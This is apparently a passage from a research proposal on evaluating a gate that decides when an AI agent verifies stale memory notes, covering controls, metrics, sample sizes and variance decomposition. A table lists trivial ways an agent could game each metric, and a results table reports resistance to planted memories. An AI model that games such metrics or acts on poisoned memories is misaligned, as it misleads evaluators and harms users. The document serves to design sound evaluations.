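At these costs, a check is worthwhile only for old notes in high-stakes tasks, which make up a quarter of the total. Checking only those notes lowers the cost from 6.2 to 2.6, while checking a random quarter lowers it only to 5.6, so most of the gate's advantage comes from choosing which notes to check. With the perfect gate, the agent still acts on five stale notes per 100 runs, nearly all of them in low-stakes tasks where a check would cost more than it saves.

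*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* has a similar control. Its agent inherits six notes and can check the records behind two of them. In one condition, the agent gets the records it asks for. In the others, the software substitutes either the record that matters most or a different one chosen at random, so the number of checks is the same in every condition.

The random control should run the same number of checks as the gate and use the same total resources on them, because some checks use more than others. These totals should match over the whole experiment. Matching them separately for old notes in high-stakes tasks would reproduce the gate's choice of where to use checks, which is what the experiment is testing.

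It also needs the gate's rule for what to do after a check. When Wang and colleagues raised the stakes, a policy that chose checks by uncertainty alone used more resources than AMV-GUARD (1.57 against 1.17). It still let harmful actions through 28.2 per cent of the time, while AMV-GUARD let none through. The difference in harmful actions could come from which checks each policy chose or from what it did after them.

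### Conditions that stay fixed

Every policy uses the same model version, settings, tools and budget. If the gate calls a model, those calls count towards the budget. The budget must be large enough for the policies' results to differ. When Ren and Zhang allowed seven model calls per attempt, no agent solved any of six multi-step tasks. With fifteen calls, success after the change ranged from zero with unchecked notes to 56 per cent with checked ones. For the same reason, they chose models that solved between 35 and 85 per cent of trial tasks.

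The evaluation needs to include some checks that use a lot of resources, because a selective gate can save little when nearly every check uses few. StaleWorld's main system had a rule for skipping checks that used too many resources, but the rule applied to only one of 691 tasks. Removing the rule raised post-change success from 0.706 to 0.709.

The policies should run in random order. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, warns that caching or changes in a model provider's service can make repeated runs less independent. Random ordering doesn't prevent this, but it keeps such changes from consistently favouring one policy.

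### Measures and how to game them

Each measure has a trivial way to score well.

| Measure | What it counts | Trivial way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Stale actions | Runs in which the agent acts on a stale note | Decline every action |
| Unnecessary checks | Checks where reuse had a lower expected cost | Never check |
| Missed checks | Reuse where a check had a lower expected cost | Always check |
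| Success | Runs with the correct result and no harmful action on the way | Re-solve everything at any price |
| Cost per success | Spending on all runs divided by successes | Skip checks when changes are rare, since losses don't count |
| Abstentions | Runs in which the agent declines to act | Never decline |
| Variance of results | Differences in success between runs of one task | Fail every time |
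| Variance of tool calls | Differences in the number of calls between runs of one task | Make the same calls whether or not they help |

The designers set how likely each note is to be stale and how serious a mistake would be, so they can count unnecessary and missed checks without judging them in hindsight.

An evaluation should report harm and completed actions together. Wang and colleagues tested many settings of AMV-GUARD, and all the stricter ones blocked every harmful original action. But the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead ranged from 0 to 46.5 per cent.

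Abstentions are harder to score. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count declining to act as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. Every task here has a correct solution, though, so an agent that abstains avoids harm but leaves the user's request undone. An abstention therefore counts as neither a success nor a stale action.

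### How many runs and tasks

If an agent's true success rate on a task is *p*, the standard error of the rate measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.5, this is about 0.16 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred. With ten runs under each of two policies, even an improvement from 50 to 80 per cent on one task could easily go unnoticed.

Averaging over many tasks gives a more precise result. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of an average over *M* tasks with *N* runs each:

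(τ² + *w*/*N*)/*M*,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Extra runs reduce only the part with *w*. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look about three times as precise as it is.

Comparing two policies on the same tasks measures their difference more precisely, because a task that is hard under one is usually hard under the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 booking tasks, and success rose from 0.534 to 0.627. Comparing the results task by task gave a standard error of 0.011 for the difference. It would have been about 0.048 if the two figures had come from unrelated tasks. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports,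 also uses a paired comparison.

The gate's benefit will still vary from task to task. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 and success rates are near 0.5. The table shows the resulting 95 per cent margin of error for the average difference between two policies in one world.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per policy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±14 points |
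| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±5.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±4.2 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | ±3.5 points |

Beyond 20 runs per task, adding tasks improves precision more than repeating the same ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends a pilot with only two or three runs per problem, then using the remaining runs on more problems. That is good advice for estimating an average score, but this evaluation also measures how much results vary between runs. The estimated standard deviation of the number of tool calls would typically be off by almost half with three runs, compared with about 16 per cent with 20.

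Twenty runs still leave some uncertainty about any one task. An agent that succeeds in all twenty has a measured variance of zero, but its true success rate could be as low as 86 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu similarly warn about estimated standard errors of zero.

With 100 tasks, three worlds and six policies, running each combination 20 times takes 36,000 runs. Ren and Zhang completed 149,400 episodes on two graphics cards, so a small research group could run this experiment.

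### Separating tasks, runs and judges

Scores can vary because the tasks differ, because the agent behaves differently from run to run, or because a judge gives the same run different marks. *MARO* notes that the verdicts of LLM judges can vary between calls even at temperature 0. StaleWorld avoids this problem by comparing databases with ordinary code, but a judge may still be necessary for free text, such as an agent's reason for abstaining. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools with images, uses code to compare the final state of the simulated apps with the expected changes, and LLM judges to assess how the agent and the simulated user behaved.

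The three sources can be separated in order:

1. The judge marks the same recordings several times. The variance between marks for one recording is the judge variance, *J*.
2. The agent repeats each task, and the judge marks each run once. The variance between those marks is *R* + *J*, where *R* is the variance between runs, so subtracting *J* gives *R*.
3. The variance between the average scores of different tasks, with *n* runs each, is *T* + (*R* + *J*)/*n*. Subtracting the second part gives *T*, the variance between tasks.

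The researchers should do this separately for each policy, since the gate may affect *R* differently from *T* or *J*. They should also log every check so they can split *R* as in the previous section.

With few repeats, the subtraction can give a negative number. A variance can't be negative, so this result means the data are too sparse to separate the two sources.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) computes confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the recordings of a task together. This avoids treating repeated attempts as separate tasks.

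How much each source contributes to the variance depends on the kind of agent. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, differences between runs accounted for 40 to 80 per cent of the variance on LLM-judged measures and 53 to 100 per cent on measures calculated by code. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) divides variance in a related way to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. If a third of the variance in single-run scores reflects real differences between configurations, averaging eight runs raises that share to 80 per cent, the paper's threshold for reliability.

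The evaluation also needs to report results for each task. In *AgentLens* (2026), a programming agent ran a benchmark five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But on 16 of the 32 test cases, the agent passed a formal check in some runs and failed it in others. A gate might make a few unstable tasks much steadier without visibly changing how much the overall score varies.

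### Applying one policy to several memory systems

A gate that works with one memory system may do badly with another. *HEAMS*, which the Quebec AI institute Mila developed with funding from Mozilla, can be used to test this. Each memory system connects through an adapter with the same four operations: retain, recall, delete and consolidate (merge or reorganise what is stored). A governance layer between the agent and the memory can apply the same retention or recall policy to any of these systems. In the published experiments, an LLM applied policies written in ordinary language.

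The choice of memory makes a large difference. The same agent's scores on the STALE benchmark ranged from 36.4 per cent with the memory system Letta to 69.8 per cent with recent history placed directly in the prompt. But the researchers tested governance only with their own prototype, MilaMem.

| Policy | Measure | Without governance | With governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Tasks in which the agent leaked private information | 57.6% | 31.8% |
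| Recall | Helpful answers | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Recall | Helpful answers without a leak | 30.9% | 46.0% |
| Retention | Prohibited facts recalled (upper limit) | 100% | 15.6% |
| Retention | Permitted facts recalled | 100% | 84.5% |
| Both | Planted memories resisted | 40.0% | 88.6% |

Governance reduced leaks and attacks, but the agent lost some useful information. An agent with no memory leaked in only 2.9 per cent of tasks, since it had almost nothing to reveal. It gave helpful answers without a leak 33.2 per cent of the time, more often than any memory system did without governance. This is another reason to include an agent without notes in the proposed experiment.

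The researchers ran each configuration once, with the agent's temperature at 1, so they could not estimate how much results vary between runs, and small differences are hard to interpret. The agent resisted 88.6 per cent of 360 attacks with both policies and 85.0 per cent with the retention policy alone, a difference of 13 attacks that could be due to chance.

*HEAMS* would need several additions for the proposed experiment. Its recall policies can only show or withhold an item, so they would need the option to check it against the live world. They also receive the agent's query but not the action it later proposes, and a gate that weighs stakes needs both. The current tests take place in chat and don't involve complex tool use. Scripted steps can already change the policy or clear the conversation between messages, and a similar step could silently edit an app's database. The experiment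 would also need repeated runs, several memory systems and a comparison of the LLM judges with human markers, none of which the researchers have done yet.

### What would count for and against the mechanism

The researchers should set the criteria before the first run. Results would support the mechanism if it:

- acts on stale notes less often than the model does when left to choose, without a meaningful loss of success;
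- has a lower total cost, including losses from mistakes, than the random control and the policies that always reuse, check or re-solve;
- abstains or re-solves no more often after irrelevant changes than when nothing has changed.

"Without a meaningful loss" needs a numerical threshold, such as five percentage points. The confidence interval would then have to exclude losses of five points or more, because failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there is none. The 200-task version would be safer for this test, since with a five-point margin of error, almost any measured loss would fail it.

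If the gate only matches the random control, its benefit comes from checking more often, and a developer could use a simpler rule. If always checking has the same or lower total cost, the gate's choices add nothing useful at those prices. If the model's own choices are just as good, the gate is unnecessary for that model on these tasks.

The claim that governance makes behaviour steadier needs a separate test. Less variation between runs of the same task would support it, provided success stayed level or rose. Lower variance with more failures would count against the mechanism. If success rose but variance did not fall, the gate would be a useful safeguard but would not have made the agent more consistent. The test also needs a model that sometimes checks a note and sometimes reuses it, unlike the model in StaleWorld, which always submitted its old answers.

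A positive result would apply only to the configuration that produced it. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system after any change to its model, prompt, tools or workflow. For a gate, that includes repeating the comparison with random checks, because a new model may change which checks are worth making.
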